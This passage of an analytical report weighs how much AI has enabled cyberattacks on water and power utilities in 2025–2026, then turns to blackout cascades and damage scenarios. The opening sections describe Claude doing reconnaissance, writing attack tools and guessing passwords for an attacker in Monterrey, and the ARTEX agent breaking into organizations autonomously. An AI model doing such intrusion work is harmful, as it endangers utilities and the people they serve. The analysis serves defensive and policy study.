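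The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish. The attacker told Claude to gather information about the office network. Claude found a server that connects the office to the industrial equipment, identified its function without any briefing on industrial systems, and rated it a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

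The techniques were already public, but Claude cut days or weeks of work to hours by writing a 17,000-line program and repairing it as parts failed. Dragos analyst Jay Deen told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment".

In Monterrey, an attacker who showed no real knowledge of industrial systems found the important server within hours. The differences between utilities' computer systems, which ought to slow attackers down, may therefore protect utilities less than they used to, at least in the early stages of an attack.

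Even with the right password, the attacker would have been several steps from an outage. Dragos says it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that current models add no new methods of attacking industrial equipment. This is fairly credible because the company could profit from alarm, yet these findings are reassuring. Dragos also argues that utilities need to monitor their internal networks, and it sells such monitoring, but in this case a password was enough to stop the attacker.

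### Iran-linked attacks and the Minnesota water systems

The attacks that did disrupt utilities in 2026 have a much weaker connection to AI. On April 7, more than five weeks after the war between the United States and Iran began, the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They warned that hackers linked to Iran had been disrupting PLCs at water, energy and local government organizations since at least March. Some victims had lost money or had to interrupt operations.

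When the agencies updated the warning on July 22, they said the hackers had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become dangerous without the operators knowing. The hackers had also moved from one manufacturer's controllers to several. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) describes the same expansion in the United States and Britain, where hackers stopped a small power plant in July.

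The hackers reached the controllers over the internet, using the manufacturers' own programming software. An engineer working from home might connect the same way, and doing so doesn't require AI.

Days after the update, hackers disrupted controls at water systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that the city asked residents to save water while workers took manual control, which took a couple of hours. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* gives the time as 90 minutes and adds that nobody lost water, because the town's tower usually holds two days' supply.

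In the attack described in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026), the water tower gave workers time, but they still had to restart the plant. The article's headline credits only the tower.

The attacks also hit larger places. In Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. They disconnected the devices and ran everything by hand. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems but said all were operating safely. Robert Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin that he could not recall "this many targets at once with operational impact".

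Published counts of the affected states, which range from six to 12, are compatible. The Bond Buyer's *Municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks* reports six states besides Minnesota, which matches the FBI's count of at least seven in University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). About two weeks later, Circuit Magazine reported intrusions at dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states. More utilities had probably come forward by then, and the later count covers several weeks of intrusions.

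A spokesperson for the California governor's emergency office told McLaughlin that the state "avoided an impact in this instance". Most other places did too. The country has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so even 100 victims would be fewer than one in a thousand.

US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The government had not formally blamed anyone by early August, and officials did not say that the hackers had used AI. Braham's mayor attributed the number of victims to two ports that many systems had left open to the internet. "Anyone who was on those ports got hit", he said in The Bond Buyer. This was a common-cause failure, and ordinary software can work through a list of devices with the same open ports.

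An earlier campaign also suggests that hackers did not need AI to reach so many sites. Starting in November 2023, when AI was much less capable, a group called CyberAv3ngers got into at least 75 controllers in the United States. The FBI and the other agencies link the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. At a waterworks in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the hackers made machines display anti-Israel messages. The 2026 attacks were more serious because they stopped pumps, but there were not clearly more of them.

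### AI-written programs for attacking Siemens controllers

About three weeks after the Minnesota attacks, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that hackers targeting controllers in the US were using AI to write attack programs disguised as ordinary monitoring tools (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The main targets included energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies said that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" for such work.

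The hackers described in the agencies' warning were studying exposed controllers and testing their tools, probably so that they could disrupt services later. They also changed some data on the controllers, perhaps as a test. But the agencies did not name the attackers or report that the AI-written programs had caused an outage.

The warning is good evidence that hackers are using AI to prepare attacks on utilities, but weak evidence that AI helped stop Braham's pump. Axios notes that the type of controller these programs target had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. The same hackers may have been responsible for both the programs and the Minnesota attacks, but they had no need for AI-written programs if the manufacturers' software already let them in.

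OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that the Iranian hacking group CyberAv3ngers had tried to use ChatGPT to research PLCs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that the security firm Recorded Future found that the group was running AI tools on its own servers by November 2026. Recorded Future had not independently connected those servers to the attacks on French refrigerators.

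The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said on November 12 that the Iranians had used a Chinese AI model to attack the refrigerators, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* objects that he offered no public technical evidence. The objection is fair, though Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter. Bessent also put the number of French stores affected at 150, while the French authorities had counted about 700 sites. A senior British cybersecurity official has said it wasn't an AI attack.

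Other accounts are more cautious. Ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, an Israeli news report, cites an Israeli expert who thought AI had helped the attackers quickly learn how to disrupt refrigeration. It also describes possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude, but says nobody has proved that the model carried out the attacks. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers have found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on infrastructure. Ynet reports that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sees a change in both the hackers' abilities and their willingness to use them. If he is right, better AI explains only part of the increase in attacks.

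### A tool that attacks many organizations at once

The clearest evidence that AI lets one group attack more targets comes from data theft. ARTEX is an AI program that searches organizations' computers for weaknesses and breaks in with little human help. Its creator released it for free in July 2026, supposedly for authorized security testing. The creator withdrew it in October after hackers abused it, but copies are still circulating.

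The FBI warned on November 13 that hackers had used ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, since at least August against organizations in energy, health care, finance and other sectors. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The FBI also said even small groups could run several campaigns at once.

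The largest numbers in the coverage are counts of attempted break-ins. In one attack through a backup service, hackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, though Infosecurity Magazine reports that they gained access to that many. Investigators had confirmed at least 162 break-ins, or about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. In another campaign, a Chinese espionage group broke into at least nine of the more than 200 organizations it targeted in 14 countries.

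A low success rate matters less to an attacker when each attempt takes little effort. At the espionage group's confirmed rate of about 4.5%, an attacker that tried 2,000 organizations would break into about 90. The rate might be lower across that many organizations, since the group presumably started with promising targets.

Other evidence points to broader campaigns. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work in an operation against about 30 organizations, according to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a suspected Chinese group whose AI agent mapped the networks of Asian technology firms and chose its own tools. The witness thought such agents could probe many more targets with very little supervision.

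None of the ARTEX cases in these accounts cut off an essential service, but the tool could help attackers get into a utility's office systems, from which they would try to reach its controls.

### What tests of hackers with AI have found

Researchers can rarely tell how much AI helped in a real attack, because they don't know what the same attackers would have managed without it, but they can make that comparison in experiments. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking exercises in which participants look for weaknesses in practice systems. The harder exercises were very difficult for novices and for people with some technical background, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no hacking expertise can now solve all of them in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

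That is a large reduction in the skill and time required. But such an exercise normally has a solution, and no operator is trying to undo the participant's work. RAND also cautions that tests of attackers alone leave out the help AI gives defenders.

Two demonstrations by security firms come closer to industrial systems. In Claroty's refrigeration test, AI reproduced half a year of the researchers' work in less than half an hour, according to Ynet. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because by then the researchers knew there was something to find. In a test by CloudSEK, someone with no knowledge of industrial controls took less than five minutes to list American systems that anyone could reach online, according to Zee News' *Iran-linked hacktivist groups target US infrastructure after Feb 28 strikes*. CloudSEK counted more than 40,000 such systems. But finding a system is only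 the first step in an attack, and search services for exposed devices existed long before these AI models.

The demonstrations are consistent with what security experts told Axios. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said that hackers once had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it. AI can now do much of that reading for them, but it cannot as easily predict how changing a setting will affect a town's water, because that depends on the local pipes, tanks and staff.

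### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a plan to use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses and tell the government and companies which to fix first, according to S&P Global (2026). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is also funding a project in which researchers, working with Vanderbilt University, are training AI agents to defend water systems' operational technology during an attack.

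AI companies have another advantage in that they can watch how customers use their models and ban hackers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. This works less well when hackers can switch to another model. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose Chinese models, partly because these had no observable safeguards when the user described the work as security testing.

Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them, and some flaws have no fix. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer of a water system's controllers has to certify each fix, and the utility may have to shut down the plant to install it.

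Suppose hackers need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and a water plant needs 90 days to install the fix. The plant is vulnerable for 60 days. If AI cuts the hackers' work to one day, the plant is vulnerable for 89 days. To get back to 60, it would have to install the fix in 61 days, but installation requires shutting down the plant, and AI can't make that convenient.

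Many of the devices in the July attacks were open to the internet, and some still had their factory passwords. A utility doesn't need advanced AI to change a password or disconnect a controller, but it does need staff to do it. In Cavendish, Vermont, two operators are responsible for both running the water and wastewater systems and protecting them from foreign governments. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures at water utilities during the Biden administration, but withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court, according to Axios.

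Some operators avoid the problem by keeping their controls offline. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept internet-connected controls out of his system because securing them would cost too much. The system loses some efficiency, but hackers cannot reach its controls directly over the internet, however good their AI is.

In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several of these companies sell the AI or security products that organizations might buy in response. Still, large utilities can probably use those products sooner than towns like Braham and Cavendish. If so, AI may improve the defenses of the utilities that serve the most people while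 leaving thousands of small ones exposed.

### Larger attacks or more of them?

| Campaign | Evidence that the attackers used AI | Effect on services |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, December 2025 to February 2026 | Strong: investigators recovered the files | None; no sign that the attacker reached the equipment |
| Iran-linked attacks on controllers, from March 2026 | No official link for the disruptions | Some interrupted operations and financial losses |
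| Minnesota and other states, July 2026 | No official link | Some plants stopped for hours; some warnings to boil water |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Official: AI-written programs | None reported; reconnaissance and preparation |
| French refrigerators, October 2026 | Bessent's claim, without public evidence | Spoiled food and fires |
| ARTEX, from August 2026 | Official: FBI | Stolen data; no known loss of an essential service |

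So far, no known attack on a utility has cut off service to more people because of AI. AI has multiplied attempts to break into organizations, and some have succeeded. It is uncertain whether AI has also multiplied attacks that disrupt utilities. Small attacks became more serious in 2026, but the war with Iran explains their timing better than AI does, and the hackers could have carried out the July attacks with ordinary software.

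However, the lack of an official link to AI is only weak evidence that AI played no part. Investigators know what Claude did in Monterrey because they recovered the attacker's files. In most attacks they see only the commands that reach the victim, which may look the same whether a person or an AI wrote them. The estimate of AI's role so far is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Future campaigns could also do more harm without reaching more towns. Braham's workers restarted their plant quickly because the pump still worked. If hackers disabled the alarms and shutdowns first, as they did elsewhere earlier in the year, a pump might run until it broke. The two days of water in the tower might then run out before a replacement arrived, especially if thirty other towns needed the same pump that week.

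## What accidental blackouts show about cascading failure

No known cyberattack has caused a large cascading failure, so the best evidence of how far one could spread comes from accidents. Official investigators have reconstructed two blackouts that each cut off power to about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) covers the one in North America. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the other, which struck Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025.

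### How a grid survives a sudden loss

Operators run the grid so that it can lose any one important line or power plant and stay reliable. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calls this the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of elements in service. If two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts (MW), operators send no more than 1,000 MW over the pair, because one line may suddenly have to carry it all. After a failure, they must rearrange the flows before anything else fails. The rule offers much less protection when several elements fail at once.

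If a power plant fails, the remaining generators cannot immediately meet demand. The shortfall comes out of the energy of their spinning parts, which slow down, and the frequency falls. The initial rate is:

rate = f0 × ΔP / (2 × E)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Take a loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), roughly three large nuclear reactors, on a grid that runs at 50 hertz:

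- E = 1,000 GW-seconds: 50 × 3 / 2,000 = 0.075 hertz per second
- E = 100 GW-seconds: 50 × 3 / 200 = 0.75 hertz per second

The 2 appears because stored energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its energy slows by about 0.5%.

Very low frequency can damage turbines, so automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers before the frequency falls that low. If they start at 49 hertz and the frequency keeps falling at its initial rate, the disconnections begin after about 13 seconds on the first grid and 1.3 seconds on the second. A large interconnection therefore gives other power plants more time to respond. In 2025, hackers attacked Polish wind and solar farms with a total capacity of 1.2 GW. Losing all of it would lower the frequency of the first grid by only 0.03 hertz per second.

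The formula describes only the first moments. It leaves out the extra power that other plants and batteries supply, the customers who lose service and any further failures. It also treats frequency as the same everywhere and does not include voltage, which turned out to be the main problem in Spain.

As a last defense, protective relays can split a grid into "islands" by disconnecting lines. An island keeps its power if its own plants can meet its demand, or if disconnecting some customers reduces demand to what those plants can supply.

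### August 2003: from Ohio to Ontario

The 2003 blackout began on August 14, when computers failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and three of its high-voltage lines failed between 3:05 and 3:57 p.m. after touching overgrown trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, by NERC, the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, lists contact with trees and operators' inability to see what was happening among the causes that this blackout shared with earlier large ones.

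Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 4:05:57 p.m. a relay made the problem worse by disconnecting another major line, Sammis-Star, although nothing had touched the line. The relay was working as designed. Such relays respond to high current and low voltage, the signs of a short circuit, but a badly overloaded line can produce the same readings.

For three minutes the grid settled after each new loss. Then two more lines failed within seconds of each other, cutting the main routes into northern Ohio from the south and west. The power flowing there from Michigan jumped from 200 to 2,300 MW. When the paths across Michigan failed too, power surged the other way around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. Relays on those lines also responded to the surge as if it were a short circuit and disconnected the lines, which split the Northeast from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection.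 By 4:13 p.m. at least 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gives several reasons why the blackout stopped where it did. The swings in voltage and current weakened with distance. Denser networks of higher-voltage lines to the south and west absorbed them better than the sparse network in Michigan. Once the connecting lines opened, the disturbance could not travel farther. The separated Northeast had too little generation and broke into smaller islands, but in most of New England generation matched demand and the power stayed on. Direct-current links from Québec also kept delivering electricity.

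The blackout might have been much smaller if northeast Ohio had had equipment that automatically disconnected some customers when voltage fell. Investigators' modeling suggests that this might have reduced or eliminated the overloads that spread the cascade.

The blackout affected parts of eight states and Ontario. Some American customers waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. If the average person waited one day, which is only a guess, the loss was 1.2 billion person-hours.

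### April 2025: Spain and Portugal

Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place within an interconnection. It depends largely on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields instead of doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, so the voltage rises if that equipment disconnects.

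In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Spanish operators reduced exports to France and connected 11 more transmission lines. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the extra lines calmed the swings but made the high voltage in Spain worse, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage.

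Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that when large plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, they also stopped absorbing about 100 megavars of reactive power. The voltage rose, and relays began disconnecting power plants to protect them. The first group disconnected, near Granada, had been absorbing another 165 megavars, so its loss raised the voltage at the next plants.

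The following timeline combines ENTSO-E's briefing on the expert panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
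| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are now open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects and the system collapses |

The lost generation alone does not explain the collapse. The three large disconnections totaled 2,010 MW, and EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, says the system had enough reserves to cover a loss of about 2 GW. But reserves, which replace missing power, do not lower a voltage that is too high.

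Automatic disconnection of customers could not stop the cascade either. It worked as designed, but its designers had planned mainly for generation shortfalls and falling frequency. In an overvoltage, disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because lines carrying less power tend to have higher voltage.

Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power. About 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32, but operators had to switch on the rest by hand, and the final phase lasted only 38 seconds. The margin between the voltages allowed on the network and those at which power plants disconnected was also small or nonexistent. Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt network reach 435 kilovolts at times, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to that level. Some had set their relays to disconnect at even lower voltages.

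The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said that a shortage of energy in spinning machines had not caused the blackout. The operator had an interest in that conclusion, but the European panel also found, using simulations, that more spinning machines would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. According to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack and that doubling the capacity of the links to other countries would not have prevented the blackout.

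The blackout barely crossed the French border. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) explains that voltage problems tend to stay local, while frequency disturbances travel. The change in frequency reached the rest of the continent, but relays opened the lines to France when the grids on either side fell out of step. A small area of southwestern France had brief disruptions, and the rest of Europe had no significant ones, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

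Portugal restored its whole grid in about 12 hours and Spain in about 16. Operators extended power inward from France and Morocco and tried to restart some Spanish regions independently, but several of those attempts failed. Voice communications failed at local grid companies and power plants, and uncontrollable solar generation made it hard to keep the restarted regions stable. If the average person was without power for eight hours, the loss was about 400 million person-hours. That is roughly 150 times the highest estimate for Ukraine's 2015 blackout, which assumes two people per meter.

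### Why small outages say little about large ones

Most blackouts are much smaller than these two, but large ones are more common than people might expect. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) studied 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days, all large enough that utilities had to report them. The chance of a blackout fell with its size according to a power law, in which each doubling in size divides the chance by roughly the same factor. In a bell curve, the chance of extreme events falls far more steeply.

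*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) extended the record to 22 years. In the Western Interconnection, the number of outages of at least a given size roughly halved each time that size doubled. The table compares the paper's figures for 1,000 outages, which would take about 200 years at the recorded rate, with what exact halving would predict from the first row.

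| Demand cut off | Outages per 1,000 | With exact halving |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 MW | 441 | 441 |
| Over 1,000 MW | 243 | About 220 |
| Over 5,000 MW | 45 | About 44 |
| Over 10,000 MW | 18 | About 22 |

Outages over 10,000 MW therefore happened about once every 11 years on average. The largest in the western record was 30,390 MW. Among outages above 100 MW, the average was about 1,500 MW and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 4,500 MW. If outage sizes followed a bell curve with those values, the chance of an outage as large as 30,390 MW would be less than one in ten billion, yet one occurred within 22 years.

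When sizes vary this much, an average can be badly misleading. Suppose nine attacks each cut off 10,000 people and a tenth cuts off 10 million. The average is 10,000 after nine attacks and just over a million after ten. Outages on the western grid behave similarly. Carreras and colleagues estimate that in about two years out of three, the average outage would be below 1,000 MW, at least a third less than the long-run average. Even a ten-year average would be within 500 MW of the long-run average only slightly more than half the time.

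The same problem applies to the six known cyberattacks on electricity. In the western record, about 2% of outages above 100 MW exceeded 10,000 MW, so a random sample of six would include none that large about 87% of the time (0.978^6 ≈ 0.87). We would therefore expect to have seen only small attacks so far even if attacks were as likely as accidents to become enormous. The six attacks don't show that they are that likely, since most of them caused no known blackout.

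Rare, large blackouts also account for much of the total harm. If the cost of an outage rises in proportion to the power lost, outages above 1,000 MW cost nearly three times as much in total as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If large outages also last longer, as they seem to in the data, they cost about 12 times as much. Both figures are rough because they depend largely on a few extreme events.

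Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes follow this pattern. Carreras and colleagues suggest that growing demand pushes the grid toward its limits until a blackout prompts utilities to strengthen it, and that this cycle keeps the grid close to the point where failures spread. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* confirms the pattern but argues that the times between blackouts do not fit this theory. The 2016 paper replies that these times look random once the analysis allows the rate of triggering events to change slowly, and that they do not test the theory in any case.

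*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) proposes a simpler explanation, that blackouts vary in size because cities do. City sizes and the number of customers affected by blackouts follow power laws with similar exponents, 1.37 and 1.31. If this is right, an attacker could affect many people by choosing a large city, without causing a cascade across several states. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) reports that other models produce failures that are either very small or very large. In such a system, a series of small outages would give even less warning of a large one.

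### How an attack would differ from an accident

Accidents are useful evidence about attacks because a blackout's size seems to depend heavily on the state of the grid and less on what started it. About half of the 427 blackouts were related to weather, and excluding them did not change the pattern. An attack that disconnected the same lines as a falling tree would set off the same physical response.

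However, accidents happen at any time, while an attacker can wait until the grid has little margin, or disconnect more elements at once than the N-1 criterion allows for. The right moment can be hard to recognize. Spain's grid was dangerously exposed for only a short time on a mild spring day, its operators did not foresee the collapse, and investigators needed almost a year to explain it. An attacker could easily recognize a heatwave, but not necessarily a surplus of reactive power in southern Spain.

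The attacker would also have to deal with relays that act on local measurements in a fraction of a second. They don't need instructions from a control room, so taking one over does not switch them off. But relays protect equipment first, and in both accidents they spread the blackout by disconnecting lines and power plants that still worked. An attacker might therefore cause a large blackout without defeating them. Relays do limit how long a blackout lasts, because equipment that disconnects in time usually remains usable. The 2016 attackers in Kyiv apparently tried to disable relays for this reason, and failed.

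The accidents probably understate how long recovery from an attack would take. Several of the Spanish engineers' restarts failed even though nobody was trying to obstruct them. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, engineers had to work around wiped computers, although they only needed to close breakers on a small part of the grid. The National Academies conclude that American utilities have invested more in preventing cyberattacks than in recovering from them, and are poorly prepared to restart a grid after one. Crews from other regions can replace a fallen pole almost anywhere, but they may not know the attacked utility's computer systems.

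Accidents also provide little evidence about failures that start in several places at once. The 2003 cascade stayed within the Eastern Interconnection, so it could not have caused a blackout in San Francisco. If separate grids use the same equipment, however, failures could start in each of them. Rooftop solar systems across Spain disconnected as the voltage rose, adding to the problem, and data from two manufacturers of their power converters link the disconnections to the high voltage.

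In *Surfing the Wave*, a grid security study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Stockton (2025) warns that attackers could exploit weaknesses common to many such systems to stop them in several US regions at once. Stockton also argues that spreading generation over millions of small sites could make the grid safer, because an attacker would have to disrupt far more targets. Which effect is stronger depends on how many of those sites share a flaw. If enough do, an attacker could start failures in the Eastern and Western grids on the same day without a failure having to spread from one to the other.

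## Scenario and risk-model estimates of a large grid attack

Estimates of the damage from a large grid attack are based on invented scenarios and on models built from expert guesses. The best-known scenario cuts power to 93 million people, while the largest grid attack in a recent risk model cuts power to about two million. The estimates differ so much mainly because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

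### The Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack on the northeastern United States. Hackers spend many months hidden in the control-room systems of power plants. On a July day they damage 50 generators, causing a cascading blackout across 15 states and Washington, D.C. About half the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait for up to two weeks.

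The blackout lasts so long partly because utilities keep undamaged plants disconnected until they understand what destroyed the others. Colonial shut its pipeline for a similar reason, so this part of the scenario is believable.

Lloyd's also modeled two worse versions. The average in the table covers everyone in the region. For example, if half the people lost power for two days and half for six, the average would be four days.

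| Version | Generators damaged | Time until 90% have power | Average time without power | Direct losses | Lost economic output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Longer repair | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The scenario was designed to find out which insurance policies would have to pay, and how much. The estimated payouts were $21 billion in the standard version and $71 billion in the extreme one. Lloyd's states that the scenario "does not predict any catastrophes" and is unlikely to happen.

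The figure of 93 million in Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) is the entire population of two regions of the grid. The appendix estimates that an outage would begin if those regions lost more than 18,000 of the 194,000 megawatts they need at peak demand, but it assumes, rather than calculates, that everyone there would then lose power. The 2003 blackout spread across much of the same area but cut off only about 50 million people, including some in Canada. The figure of 93 million is therefore close to the maximum for that part of the country.

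Lloyd's also judged the scenario likely enough to fall within the 1-in-200-year standard for events that insurers must be able to survive. An event with a 1-in-200 chance each year has a nearly 10% chance of happening within 20 years. But the evidence for this judgment is poor. The appendix estimates how often large outages happen from a database of 1,102 past outages, and even an accurate record of storms would not show how often a government will decide to attack. The database also contains impossible entries, such as a thunderstorm in July 2012 that cut off 330,000 megawatts in one region, far more than that region and its neighbor use together at their peak. The resulting curve puts the 1-in-200-year loss at 431,000 megawatts.

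The cost estimates are also uncertain. Lloyd's took the value of lost electricity from a survey of 267 business sites in Austria and applied the figures for a 48-hour outage to outages lasting weeks. In that survey, the cost of each missing kilowatt-hour falls from $81 over 4 hours to $37 over 48 hours for shops and wholesalers, but rises from $1.70 to $2.21 for households. A dollar estimate therefore mostly measures lost business and gives little weight to the people for whom a long blackout is most dangerous.

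### What $100 billion of damage would require

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, works backward from $100 billion of damage to the kind of attack that would cause it. It estimates that a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week would do that much damage.

This nearly matches the middle version of the Lloyd's scenario, in which 93 million people lose power for an average of eight days and direct losses are $130 billion. GovAI's figures imply about $6 of damage per person-hour without power, compared with about $7 for Lloyd's direct losses and about $30 for its five-year losses. At the $30 rate, an outage affecting 100 million people would cause $100 billion of damage in about a day and a half. A dollar figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which losses it includes.

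GovAI examined two ways attackers could cause such a long blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, which takes a long time to repair or replace, or they could set off a cascading failure and then keep the power from being restored. A cascade alone may not cause a long enough blackout. Spain, for example, restored its whole grid about 16 hours after a cascading failure.

GovAI concluded that the main constraint on either route is coordination, because the attackers would need to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither depends on one especially difficult technical step, which makes the danger hard to test for. An AI company could check whether its model is able to break into one type of device, but it is much harder to test whether the model could help an organization run a hundred different operations and have them all ready on the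 same day.

GovAI therefore advises against using the $100 billion attack scenario to trigger costly safeguards designed for it. An AI system that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. Leading governments may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them in peacetime, so it is unclear how better AI would affect their behavior.

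The argument about unskilled attackers is only partly convincing. It works if the safeguards against those more serious risks would also prevent attacks on the grid. Tighter control over who can use a model would help with both, but a filter that blocks questions about dangerous biological viruses would not protect the grid.

GovAI considers $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier" and a more useful warning level. At $6 per person-hour, $10 billion corresponds to 50 million people losing power for about 33 hours, somewhat worse than the 2003 blackout. Attackers might manage this with a single cascading failure on a day when the grid was already strained, without having to destroy equipment or obstruct repairs for a week.

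### The scenarios compared in person-hours

GovAI also estimates that its scenario is four orders of magnitude, or roughly 10,000 times, more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The largest recorded one with known figures is the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, and the claim is easy to check:

- GovAI's scenario: 100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours
- Ukraine, 2015: 225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours

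The ratio is about 12,000, but its numerator counts people and its denominator counts electricity meters. Assuming two people per meter doubles the Ukrainian loss and lowers the ratio to about 6,200. If the average customer was also without power for only three hours, the ratio returns to about 12,000. "Four orders of magnitude" fairly describes all of these ratios.

The table puts the other cases on the same scale, again assuming two people per meter. The durations for the 2003 and 2025 cases and the two utility attacks are guesses. The utility attacks come from the risk model described below.

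| Case | People without power | Average duration | Person-hours lost | Multiple of Ukraine, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (highest estimate) | 450,000 | 6 hours | 2.7 million | 1 |
| Modeled attack on a smaller utility | 100,000 | 1 day | 2.4 million | 0.9 |
| Modeled attack on a large utility | 2 million | 1 day | 48 million | 18 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (accident) | 50 million | 8 hours | 400 million | 150 |
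| North America, 2003 (accident) | 50 million | 1 day | 1.2 billion | 440 |
| Lloyd's, standard version | 93 million | 3.8 days | 8.4 billion | 3,100 |
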